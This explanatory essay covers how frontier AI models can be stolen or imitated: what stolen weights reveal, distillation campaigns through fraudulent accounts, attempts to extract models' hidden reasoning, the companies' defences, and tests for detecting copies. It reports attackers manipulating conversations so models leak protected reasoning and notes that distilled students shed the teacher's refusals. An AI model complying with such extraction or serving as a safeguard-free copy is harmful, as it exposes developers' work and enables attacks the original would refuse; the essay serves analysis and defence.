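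The sizes leave out several things the thief needs. Attention splits the 8,192 numbers into groups, called heads, and makes a separate comparison in each. A design with 64 heads of 128 numbers has query blocks of the same size as one with 128 heads of 64. The router block shows that there are 896 experts, but not that Kimi K3 uses 16 of them for each token. The list that matches token numbers to pieces of text is normally in a separate file. The activation function, the simple rule that each unit applies to its sum, isn't a weight.

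The two-input network used the rule max(0, z), and its correct outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0. If a thief leaves the rule out and passes on z unchanged, the same nine weights give 2, 1, 1, 0. If the thief guesses that the rule removes minus signs, the weights give −2, 1, 1, 0. Both versions are right for three of the four inputs, so a thief who tested only those three would think the copy worked. A large model with a similar mistake might write fluently but do badly on difficult problems. A commenter on LessWrong suspects that language models are so resilient that they might work even with the wrong activation function.

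The same commenter points out that if every layer uses the same standard activation function, the thief can try each candidate and keep the one that scores best. Five candidates would take five tests. If each of the 80 layers could use a different one, there would be 5^80 combinations, or about 10^56, far too many to try. But the thief could test one part at a time by giving the model ordinary text and checking how much probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next. If correcting one part raises that probability, they can keep the correction and go on to the next part.

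Another commenter recalls that even Gemma, Google's open-weight model, took a fair amount of work to get running properly, although people had a program for running it, albeit a faulty one, and a paper describing its design. For a bare list of named tensors, the commenter guesses that the job could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the architecture is new. That range is too wide to plan with, but the lower end would not stop a government, which can put a hundred engineers on the problem.

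### What else a thief is likely to get

Several people in the LessWrong discussion think the question is unrealistic, because a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach the code too. This seems right for the code that runs the model. A computer that answers customers' requests needs both the code and the weights, so an intruder there would find both. The person who asked the question concluded that when experts talk about stealing weights, they also mean stealing whatever else is needed to run the model.

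A model is trained and run by different programs, and the training data and records of failed experiments may be stored elsewhere. But this know-how is probably easier to steal than the weights, because so many people and machines hold some of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts to rate ways of obtaining it, and they considered spying through people highly feasible for attackers at every level. Aschenbrenner described researchers gossiping at parties in San Francisco and secrets visible through office windows, and noted that a Chinese company could offer someone who knew such secrets $100 million to change jobs. So even if know-how is the more valuable asset, that should give its owner little reassurance.

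The estimate of three to eight months also assumes that the thief steals only once. A spy with lasting access could take each new model as the developer finished it, so the stolen copy would stay nearly up to date. Banerjee suggests that thieves might get only one chance, since the company would tighten its security after discovering a theft, but he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without offering evidence, that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night.

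A few months are enough for some purposes. Someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a weapon needs the model only until they have finished, so a better model released later makes no difference to them. Sytsma argues that governments should prepare defences against a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap; a theft leaves them less time to do so.

### What a thief can learn from the copy itself

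The weights may contain some of the developer's know-how besides the architecture. According to Banerjee, if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, or if the model keeps learning while the company's staff use it, someone with a copy might get trade secrets by asking for them. A reader of his post objects that today's leading models don't disclose the methods behind them, and doubts that those methods are in the training data. The holder of a copy can at least ask as often as they like, with no filter on the answers.

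The thief can also look for traces of the training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on and sometimes reproduce it. If the thief also has a version from before the last stage of training, comparing the weights can give further clues. In the simplest kind of training, each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero stays the same. The embedding block in the example has one row for each token, and when the model uses a separate block for its output, a row changes only if its token appears in the training text. If the rows for "ibuprofen" and "dosage" have changed and the row for "touchdown" has not, the developer has probably been fine-tuning the model on medical text, and the thief can look for similar text.

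This works less well for the main training run. The thief is unlikely to have the random numbers the run started from, almost every token will have appeared many times, and some training methods change all the weights a little at every step. A thief who worked out the subjects of the training data would still lack the data itself, and wouldn't know how the developer cleaned it or in what order it was used. A copy therefore probably reveals more about the final stages of training than about the main run.

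The most serious objection to the know-how argument is that a capable enough model could supply the know-how. Aschenbrenner made this exception in the essay where he dismissed the theft of GPT-4. He wrote that if China stole a model that could do the work of AI researchers, it could use the model to automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and any American lead would vanish. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster.

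Suppose the thief's laboratory is twelve months of ordinary research behind the owner's, and the model makes both work five times faster. The thief reaches the owner's present position in 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. The owner does another twelve months' worth of work in that time and stays ahead, but the gap in calendar time shrinks from a year to about ten weeks. Without the theft, the owner would still have done twelve months' worth of work in those ten weeks, and the other laboratory only 2.4. In this case, a copy is worth most to a laboratory that already has the chips and staff to use it. The calculation assumes that research speeds up as much as the researchers do, which will not be true if experiments have to wait for computing time.

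### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could settle some of the disagreement by experiment. To measure how much a missing architecture slows a thief down, they could give an outside team only the tensors from a new open-weight model whose design the team doesn't know, then time how long the team takes to reproduce the model's published scores. The test would be most informative if the design were unusual.

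It is harder to test whether having a model's weights helps the holder learn to make the next one, but companies that build products on other people's open weights offer some evidence. Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, shows that a company can improve a model it did not train. If such companies go on to train competitive models from scratch, having the weights may have helped them learn how. If they keep building on new free releases, it probably hasn't. But the first result could also come from hiring experienced people, and the second could mean only that downloading a model is cheaper than training one.

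The value of a copy as a research assistant depends on how much a leading model speeds up a laboratory that is behind. One could measure this by giving the model to one of two similar teams with the same chips and comparing their progress after a few months. AI companies can already measure something similar when their own staff start using a new model, although a team without the company's data and tools might gain less. If the speed-up is small, the three-to-eight-month estimate holds for most thieves who get a single copy. If it is close to Banerjee's factor of five, the estimate would be far too low for a thief with enough chips.

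## The view that a model can be imitated without its weights

Only an exact copy of a model requires its weights. A competitor who would settle for something similar can buy the model's answers, or get them through false accounts, and train another model on them. On this view, neither opacity nor guarding the weights protects the developer much, because the service supplies the answers an imitator needs. American AI companies and security agencies are the most vocal proponents of this view, and they have published figures on how often such copying happens, though these are better evidence of how hard rivals are trying than of how much they gain.

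### How distillation works

In the method researchers call distillation, a weaker model, the student, trains on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The imitator writes prompts that cover the skills they want, perhaps a few thousand mathematics problems or several million requests of all kinds, and sends them to the teacher. They then discard the bad answers and fine-tune the student on the rest.

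During this fine-tuning, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each token the teacher wrote, the training program takes the probability p that the student gave it and calculates a penalty of −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. For example, if the teacher answered a question about Australia's capital with "It is Canberra" and the student gave "Sydney" a higher probability, the penalty would be larger than if the student had favoured "Canberra".

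| Teacher's token | Student's probability for it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It | 50% | 0.69 |
| is | 80% | 0.22 |
| Canberra | 10% | 2.30 |

The program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of 3.22. Most of the adjustment comes from "Canberra", the token to which the student had given a low probability. After enough examples, the student's answers are much like the teacher's on questions of the same kind.

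Unlike the holder of a copy, the imitator doesn't see the teacher's probabilities, such as the earlier 93% for Canberra, 4% for Sydney and 1% for Melbourne. An imitator could estimate them by asking the same question a thousand times and counting about 930, 40 and 10 of these answers, provided the service picks tokens strictly by those probabilities. But this takes a thousand requests to learn about a single token, so the money is normally better spent on a thousand different questions.

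Companies can distil their own models more easily than outsiders can. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, explains that they can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate results of its calculations. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

A fairly small set of answers can be worth collecting. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November 2026. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that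 the attraction is that a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it.

A teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses DeepSeek of using Claude for this scoring. A student trained this way can learn to give answers the teacher never wrote, so the teacher's own answers don't strictly limit what the student can do.

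### What the student doesn't get

The student never receives the teacher's weights. It has its own architecture and adjusts its own weights, which may be far fewer than the teacher's. Like the imitation of the two-input network, it may calculate its answers differently and give different answers from the teacher on questions nobody tried. The imitator doesn't find out how the teacher works, but doesn't need to know this to train the student.

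The student doesn't reliably get the teacher's safeguards either. The teacher will refuse few ordinary programming tasks, so if those are the prompts, the training data contains few refusals, and the imitator can delete them. Filters and account monitoring are outside the model, so the student can't learn them from the teacher's answers. OpenAI gives this as a safety reason for objecting to distillation, in addition to its commercial reasons. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, it warns that someone could distil a model's computer security skills and use the student for attacks the teacher would have refused to help with.

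### The campaigns that American companies report

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it identified the companies by matching internet addresses, payment methods and other data, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security, a site on law and national security. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for over 150,000, or about 1%.

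We can make a rough estimate of what 16 million answers would cost. Suppose they averaged 1,000 tokens each, at a price of $25 per million tokens:

16 million answers × 1,000 tokens = 16 billion tokens

16,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $400,000

That figure is about half of one percent of the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. It excludes the cost of the prompts, which can be much longer than the answers in programming work, and the cost of building and training the student. Even if the total were ten times higher, it would be small for a company that trains large models.

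In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In September, Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. If this is right, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were reading Claude's answers, and Moonshot could collect real questions along with good answers. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

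The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI then officially backed the accusations in a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that the six companies took billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that lets Chinese companies get round the American companies' ban on customers in China. They also claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy.

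### The dates in the advisory

The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve American models came out after R1.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
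| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek V3* | *December 2024* |
| *DeepSeek R1* | *January 2025* |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

OpenAI did not use the remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", although it has sold models with similar names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period when DeepSeek supposedly used it.

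The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name for the rest of that year, and these could have learned from most of the models on the list. But the original R1 is the one that alarmed American companies, because it was good at reasoning through problems step by step. None of the listed models that existed at the time was a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1, which was one, isn't on the list. So the list does little to explain the original R1, whatever DeepSeek may have done with o1.

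Despite these mistakes, there is evidence that the campaigns happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report them from their own records, and the Chinese papers openly describe training on American models' answers. But the agencies need more careful evidence for their claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, and the confusion over dates makes that claim harder to trust.

The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is at least possible. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and people were already arguing about K3's origins in July, so Moonshot would have had less than two months. That is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and fine-tune a pretrained model on them, but probably too short for the main training run of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

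### The Chinese replies

According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that month that he couldn't yet judge whether Moonshot had trained on his company's models. The denial doesn't necessarily rule out that some of K3's training data came from other companies' models.

Chinese officials have defended the practice more than they have denied it. When American officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins, so they seem to think they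 may have reason to worry.

The officials are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says that leading laboratories use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds AI models, has defended it as an important principle of how open-source AI works, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* The American companies object to rivals doing it without permission, through false accounts and against the terms of service, but whether that is illegal doesn't affect whether distillation works.

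### How much imitation achieves

Reuters concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but can help developers keep selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run. The academic papers and patents it reviewed mostly describe modest projects of this kind. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to write such plans. A company wouldn't describe a secret campaign in a paper or patent, though, so the review may understate what the leading Chinese companies do.

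People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

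CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make a lasting gain from every generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. This seems the right order, since the campaign figures don't show how much distillation contributes.

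DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges with Claude, far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, which suggests that Claude contributed little to DeepSeek's models. But Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude, and only those it detected. And 150,000 is about thirty times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers thought worth training on, so even this many could have mattered if DeepSeek chose its questions well.

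The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports between closed and open-weight models doesn't settle the matter either, because it has two plausible explanations. If Chinese companies depended on imitation, we would expect them to trail by a few months while they waited for each new model, collected its answers and trained on them. We would expect a similar lag if they were doing their own research with fewer chips.

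Imitation also depends on what the imitator already has. The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples could not have produced a capable model from nothing, so they started with one that Alibaba had already trained. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers the imitator collects and partly on the computing power available for training. Distillation therefore saves some of the work of making a good model, most likely in the later stages of training, but someone still has to do the rest. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on distillation too heavily could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies they learn from.

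### Hidden reasoning

American companies can't hide the answers they sell, but they can hide the reasoning that many of their models write out before answering a difficult question. This reasoning is often much longer than the answer. OpenAI calls it protected reasoning and shows customers only a summary.

Suppose someone asks for the smallest number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. The answer is 23. In its hidden reasoning, the model might start by listing numbers that leave 2 when divided by 3, then abandon that as slow. It might then use the fact that a number leaving 2 when divided by both 3 and 7 must be 2 more than a multiple of 21. The candidates are then 2, 23, 44 and so on, and 23 is the first that leaves 3 when divided by 5. Someone reading the summary might learn only that the model combined the conditions and checked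 the candidates.

An answer such as "23" teaches a student model one fact, but the full working also shows it a method for solving other problems, including how to recognise an unpromising start and change course. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

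The developer creates this opacity on purpose. Strictly speaking, it is secrecy, because the developer's staff can read the text. Even the full text wouldn't explain how the weights work, since it is only their output. An imitator can use the method in the example without knowing anything about the calculations behind it. Companies that can't explain their models therefore still have valuable, readable text to hide.

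People who try to copy a model through its outputs have had trouble hiding it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, begun on 1 July, to extract protected reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, the company recorded 16,000 requests characteristic of the attempt from more than 4,000 users, an average of at most four each. It later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, and had stopped all of it by 28 July. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

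The operators manipulated conversations so that OpenAI's models reproduced the hidden text in readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but said it couldn't tell whether a single group was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

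Academic researchers, mostly based in Germany, reported in August 2026 that they had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. All three companies have since blocked the method. The security company Xint then found another gap in OpenAI's protection, which OpenAI closed on 23 October after paying a $6,000 reward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

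### Whether hidden reasoning makes a better student

Hiding a model's reasoning protects its developer only if student models learn noticeably more from the reasoning than from what customers can already see. OpenAI tested this and published the results on 20 November 2026. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive computer security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model on the teacher's work. One student also got the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that a customer would see, while the other got the exact reasoning. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning.

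It tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and similar programs, and on another security test, SEC-bench Pro. These scores are for the largest computing budget in the study, about 520,000 tokens, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

| Test | Stage of training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
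|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the exact reasoning gave a clear advantage at this budget, but not always at smaller ones. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning alone, but after reinforcement learning it led only at the largest budget. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on the exact reasoning scored 13.6%, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished.

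OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much dangerous skill passes to a student. The scores support this for people who can afford a lot of computing, which might well include someone trying to break into an important system. But they also show that an imitator who fails to get the reasoning can make up a good part of the loss by training the student more. On both tests, the student that had summaries and reinforcement learning beat the student that had the exact reasoning and no reinforcement learning, scoring 30.6% against 13.3% on SEC-bench Pro.

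Two months before OpenAI's results, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that student models trained on data easily obtained from today's APIs improved as much at reasoning, after reinforcement learning, as students trained on the full hidden text. They argue that earlier studies overstated the strength of defences by testing students straight after distillation, whereas a real imitator would keep training. OpenAI's results match theirs at low budgets but not at the highest one.

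The two studies used different students, data and tests, so we can't say which is closer to the truth for a large company. OpenAI's covers one student model and one training procedure, and the company says it is still testing others. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that what it hides is valuable. An outside team could check the result by giving the students far more reinforcement learning and seeing whether the gap at the largest budget closes. The team could also include a student that had the same reinforcement learning but no data from the teacher. This would measure how much distillation adds overall, which comparing summaries with exact reasoning doesn't do.

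### How well the defences work

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. Separate programs called classifiers check requests for such attempts and outputs for leaks. Since GPT-6.2 was released on 17 November, the system also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards that reasoning if someone rewrites the earlier messages. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

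OpenAI tested these measures with six AI models acting as attackers that adapted to the system's responses. Their success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for reasoning from an earlier request, and from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning from the current one. The higher figures are for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the lower ones for GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, so both the model and the safeguards changed. OpenAI made all the measurements itself.

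How this affects an imitator depends on how many attempts they can make. Suppose they want 100,000 pieces of reasoning, and each successful attempt yields one.

| Attack | Attempts needed against GPT-6 Astra | Attempts needed against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 185,000 | 50 million |
| Reasoning from the current request | 437,000 | 11 million |

Eleven million attempts is fewer than the number of exchanges MiniMax reportedly had with Claude, so the defence depends on noticing the failed attempts and closing the accounts before the imitator can make millions more. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it reported in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. The calculation also holds only if imitators have no better attack than OpenAI's test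 models found. Xint's discovery, made while OpenAI was already strengthening its protection, is a reason to doubt that.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports a similar improvement, citing "early evidence" that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it is harder to interpret than OpenAI's test results because a company can count only the extraction it notices. If some distillers have switched to a method Anthropic doesn't recognise, the switch would look like a reduction.

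These defences also make things worse for honest customers. Many programs built on OpenAI's models shorten or summarise old messages to save money. With the new models, this can make the system discard the reasoning that came after those messages. The model then has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives a worse answer. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says its classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic also admits it has turned away significant revenue. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure.

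The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. This would protect the answers as well as the reasoning. But a customer who was wrongly suspected might rely on a subtly worse answer, whereas they would notice a refusal and could complain. A company would therefore need to be very sure of its suspicions before altering answers.

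Stronger defences may not make rivals give up. Javaheri and colleagues think any defence is likely to fail if it reveals enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, as a useful summary may. They see more promise in defences that analyse large batches of requests together. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they raise its cost or lower the quality of the resulting models, and that governments might need other policies.

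If the new defences work as well as the companies claim, they will also test the American official's belief that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. The effect would take time to appear, because Chinese companies can keep using the answers they have already collected. But if the official is right, the gap should widen during 2027 as these companies train on older and scarcer data. If the gap stays at a few months, their own research probably matters more than the official thinks, or they have found ways to learn from the answers alone. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because on 16 November 2026 the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, which should slow Chinese companies whether or not they distil.

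## Whether every trained model is unique, and whether a copy can be recognised

The argument over distillation would be easier to settle if people could tell where a model came from by examining it. Whether they can depends on how similar two models are when neither was copied from the other. Two training runs almost never end at the same weights, even when the same people run the same program on the same data, so an identical file is as good as proof of copying. Copying is harder to recognise when a thief has altered the file, or when someone has imitated the model without ever having the file.

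### Why two training runs give different weights

The training program starts by giving each weight its own random value, because two hidden units in the same layer that started with identical weights would get identical corrections at every step and never learn different functions. The program also shuffles the training examples and works through them in small batches. Each correction depends on the weights produced by earlier batches, so a different order leads to different weights.

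Developers can control both kinds of chance with a seed, a number from which the program generates all its random values. Reusing a seed gives the same starting weights and shuffling.

A seed doesn't control rounding, however. Computers store numbers with limited precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI, keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even whole numbers. It rounds 257 to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore gives two answers, depending on where we start:

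(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Training programs usually add up long sums in a more precise format, which makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. A GPU, the chip most often used for training, may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the results in a pattern specific to the hardware, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can check. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that some operations add the partial sums in whatever order they arrive, and that order can change from run to run.

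Differences between training runs start out tiny but grow, because each step of training builds on the last. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. In the experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the weights of GPU runs diverged within 100 steps, although everything else was the same. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites another finding by Summers and Dinneen, that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

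Models can differ in their weights without differing in quality. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much a standard quality score for image generators varied between training runs. The standard deviation was 0.438 when all the random choices varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights did, and 0.221 when only the data order did. With every seed fixed, 24 runs that differed only through rounding had a standard deviation of 0.047, less than the noise in the score itself.

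### Whether developers can repeat a run exactly

Developers can repeat a run exactly if they plan for it. The experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) produced the same network every time once all the seeds were fixed, whereas the 2021 experiments did so only on ordinary processors, not on GPUs. The most likely reason is a difference in software, since many programs have a mode that makes the chip add numbers in a fixed order.

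That mode makes training slower, by about 15% in the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites a case where matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network, became about 20% slower when engineers rewrote the code to keep the order fixed. It also reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable, so the slowdown doesn't rule out repeatable training for large models.

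A training run that repeats exactly on one machine may still give different results on another type of chip. *OPEN-1B* solves this problem too, and provides a public tool that lets anyone check any step of the model's training on common hardware, including Apple's computers.

Records like these could help a developer falsely accused of copying. An auditor could pick a few steps at random, rerun them and see whether the weights come out the same. A thief would struggle to pass such an audit, because they would need a training run that starts from random numbers and ends at the stolen weights. But the developer would have to show the auditor its data and code, which a company might be reluctant to do even to clear its name.

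### Different weights that compute the same thing

Two files can also contain different numbers and still be the same model in practice. The two-input network from the first section has nine weights: 1, 1, 0 for the first hidden unit; 1, 1, −1 for the second; and 1, −2, 0 for the output. Swapping the two hidden units changes the file to 1, 1, −1; 1, 1, 0; −2, 1, 0. The network still adds the same two terms, but in the other order, so its output is the same for every input.

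We can also double the second unit's incoming weights and bias, from 1, 1, −1 to 2, 2, −2. The unit then outputs twice as much, and halving its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 cancels this exactly. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many different files can represent this one small network.

A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings, or n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, which is 2 for two units and 3,628,800 for ten. One layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 such units, so its number of orderings has more than 53,000 digits.

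A thief can therefore shuffle a stolen model's units in a few minutes, without understanding any of them, and get a file that works just as well but doesn't match the original number for number. Anyone looking for copies needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the order of the units.

### How alike independent models are

They also need to know how much two honestly made models have in common. There is evidence that models with similar test scores can still differ, partly by chance, in how they treat unfamiliar inputs. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds. The models did about equally well on the usual test, but their results were much further apart on unusual tests. For example, models that diagnosed eye disease from photographs varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training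 data.

Other researchers think that independent models are more alike than their weights suggest. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) argue that many of the differences are only in the order of the units. One way to test this is to average the weights of two networks. If we average our two-input network with its swapped version, we get 1, 1, −0.5, then 1, 1, −0.5 again, then −0.5, −0.5, 0. This network outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, although both networks we averaged give the correct outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0. If we undo the swap first, the average is the original network.

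Ainsworth and colleagues took image-recognition networks that had started from different random weights and reordered the units of one to match the other's. For one common design, they could then blend the two networks in any proportion without increasing the error. This suggests that the two training runs had found nearly the same solution, with the units in a different order. But this isn't always the case, as they show with a counterexample.

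Their method has had problems with more than two networks. It moves each network towards the average of the others, but as *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out, that average may be a bad network, like the one above. Merging the networks in pairs avoids this but takes more computation. We also can't tell from success with small image networks whether two large language models from different companies would line up.

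In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader hypothesis, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations (the intermediate numbers a model calculates for an input) grow more alike, even if the models have different designs or one was trained on text and the other on images.

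Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, retested this after working out how much similarity would appear by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared, but models still became more alike in which items they place close together. For example, two models might both place "wolf" and "fox" closest to "dog" but differ in how far away they place them.

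Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the overall similarity, so the question is still open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what they converge to.

Even the weaker version of the claim is a reason for caution when someone suspects copying. If good models resemble each other because they describe the same world, resemblance is poor evidence of theft. A useful test has to look for chance features of training that two developers wouldn't reproduce independently.

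### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the random values a model's weights start from to test whether two models were trained independently. Suppose two models each have a layer of ten hidden units. A program pairs each unit in the first model with the unit in the second that has the most similar weights, using each unit only once. If the second model was made by fine-tuning the first, each unit will probably match the unit in the same position, because fine-tuning changes the weights without reordering the units. If the models started from separate random values, the matches will come in a random order, and the chance of all ten units matching by position is one in 3,628,800.

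A real layer has thousands of units, and a model has dozens of layers, so the test can be extremely sensitive. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it detected all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs they list, the probability of so close a match by chance was below 10^−307, about the smallest number the computer could represent. The test detected the relationship even for Llemma, which had gone through further training equal to 37.5% of the original model's.

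The test also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, was derived from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2.

False alarms are rare if the tester requires a strong match. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the data order, and compared them at four points in training with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 probabilities was 0.027. Someone using the common threshold of 0.05 would have called that a match, but about one of 16 results should fall below 0.05 by luck, and 0.027 is far higher than the values for related models.

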